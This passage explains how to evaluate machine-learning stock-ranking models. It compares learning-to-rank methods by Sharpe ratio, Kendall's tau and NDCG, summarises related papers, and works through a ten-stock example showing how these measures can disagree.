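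Kendall's tau in the table is the share of all stock pairs ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order. The NDCG figures cover the 100 positions at each end of the ranking.

| Method | Type | Sharpe ratio | Kendall's tau | NDCG, long leg | NDCG, short leg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | None | 0.16 | 0.000 | 0.549 | 0.552 |
| Momentum adjusted for volatility | Fixed rule | 0.70 | 0.013 | 0.562 | 0.555 |
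| RankNet | Pairwise | 1.50 | 0.032 | 0.576 | 0.575 |
| LambdaMART | Pairwise | 2.16 | 0.032 | 0.576 | 0.585 |
| ListNet | Listwise | 1.97 | 0.033 | 0.578 | 0.579 |
| ListMLE | Listwise | 1.61 | 0.020 | 0.565 | 0.567 |

A random order has an NDCG of 0.55, so a score of 0.58 shows only a little skill. A tau of 0.032 means that 51.6% of pairs were in the right order.

LambdaMART and RankNet order all pairs equally well and have the same NDCG for the long leg, but LambdaMART has a much higher Sharpe ratio because it ranks stocks better at the bottom. With every decile scaled to about the same volatility, LambdaMART's lowest decile returned 1.2% a year and RankNet's 4.3%, while their top deciles returned 20.1% and 20.2%. LambdaMART normally trains for accuracy at the top of the list, so in data this noisy the training target does not reliably determine which part of the ranking a model predicts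 best.

The study's comparison with squared-error training is less convincing. The only network trained that way had a Sharpe ratio of 0.27, below that of the simple momentum rule, and Poh and colleagues suspect that it fitted noise. Beating it is weak evidence that a model would beat a well-trained regression.

*Constructing long-short stock portfolio with a new listwise learn-to-rank algorithm* (Zhang, Wu and Chen, 2021) adapts ListMLE for investors who trade both ends of the list, using a loss that emphasizes the top and the bottom. *On Evaluating Loss Functions for Stock Ranking* (2025) tests squared error, pairwise and listwise losses on a single type of network, which better isolates the effect of the loss. It also tests mixtures of squared error and a pairwise loss, some of which weight certain ranks more heavily. *LambdaRankIC* (2026) trains directly for the rank IC, which, according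 to the paper, earlier learning-to-rank studies in finance had not done.

The network in Yuan and Zhang's *Optimizing portfolio weights with machine learning* (2025) sets each stock's weight itself, like the direct method of Jensen and colleagues. Its loss is based on the portfolio's return, with an extra penalty for volatility. The portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 4.06 from 1987 to 2021, higher than that from forecasting returns and then sorting. When Yuan and Zhang included trading costs in the loss, the portfolio traded less and held more liquid stocks.

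### Two rankings under the same measures

Suppose ten stocks return 12, 7, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, −1, −4 and −9% in one month. The tails model ranks the best and worst stocks correctly but misorders the rest. The middle model ranks nearly all the stocks correctly but misplaces those two. Each row lists returns from the highest forecast to the lowest.

| Forecast position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
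|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tails model (%) | 12 | 1 | −1 | 7 | 0 | 3 | −4 | 4 | 2 | −9 |
| Middle model (%) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 2 | 1 | −9 | 0 | −1 | −4 |

With ten stocks, each decile holds one. For NDCG, the grades run from 9 for the best return to 0 for the worst, and all ten positions count.

| Measure | Tails model | Middle model | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decile spread (%) | 21.0 | 11.0 | Tails |
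| Quintile spread (%) | 10.0 | 8.0 | Tails |
| Top three minus bottom three (%) | 5.0 | 6.3 | Middle |
| Rank IC | 0.41 | 0.85 | Middle |
| IC, evenly spaced forecasts | 0.60 | 0.68 | Middle |
| IC, forecasts stretched at the ends | 0.73 | 0.61 | Tails |
| NDCG, with the formula above | 0.90 | 0.78 | Tails |
| NDCG, with $g$ in place of $2^g-1$ | 0.92 | 0.96 | Middle |

The IC weights each return by the size of the forecast, so the comparison between the models depends on how the forecasts are spaced. In the stretched case, both models' forecasts take the same values as the returns, from 12, 7 and 4 down to −9. Each model's ranking of the stocks is unchanged, but the first and last positions count for more.

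Which model NDCG favours also depends on the gain formula. With a gain of $2^g-1$ for grade $g$, the best stock counts about twice as much as the next best, which rewards the tails model for putting it first. With plain grades as gains, it counts only an eighth more. A study that reports NDCG therefore needs to give the formula as well as the number of positions covered.

### What a disagreement reveals

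If one model has a larger decile spread but another has a higher rank IC, the first probably separates the extremes better and the second orders the rest of the stocks better. The decile returns can confirm this.

A gap between the IC and the rank IC suggests that a few extreme returns or forecasts have a large effect. A useful check is then whether the result holds without microcaps. If the ranking measures agree but the Sharpe ratios differ, the cause may be risk, as with the two networks of Wong and colleagues.

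A classifier trained to find the top and bottom tenths of stocks has an advantage on the decile spread, and a model trained on ranks has an advantage on the rank IC. A model that also outperforms other models on a measure it was not trained for therefore gives stronger evidence of general forecasting skill.
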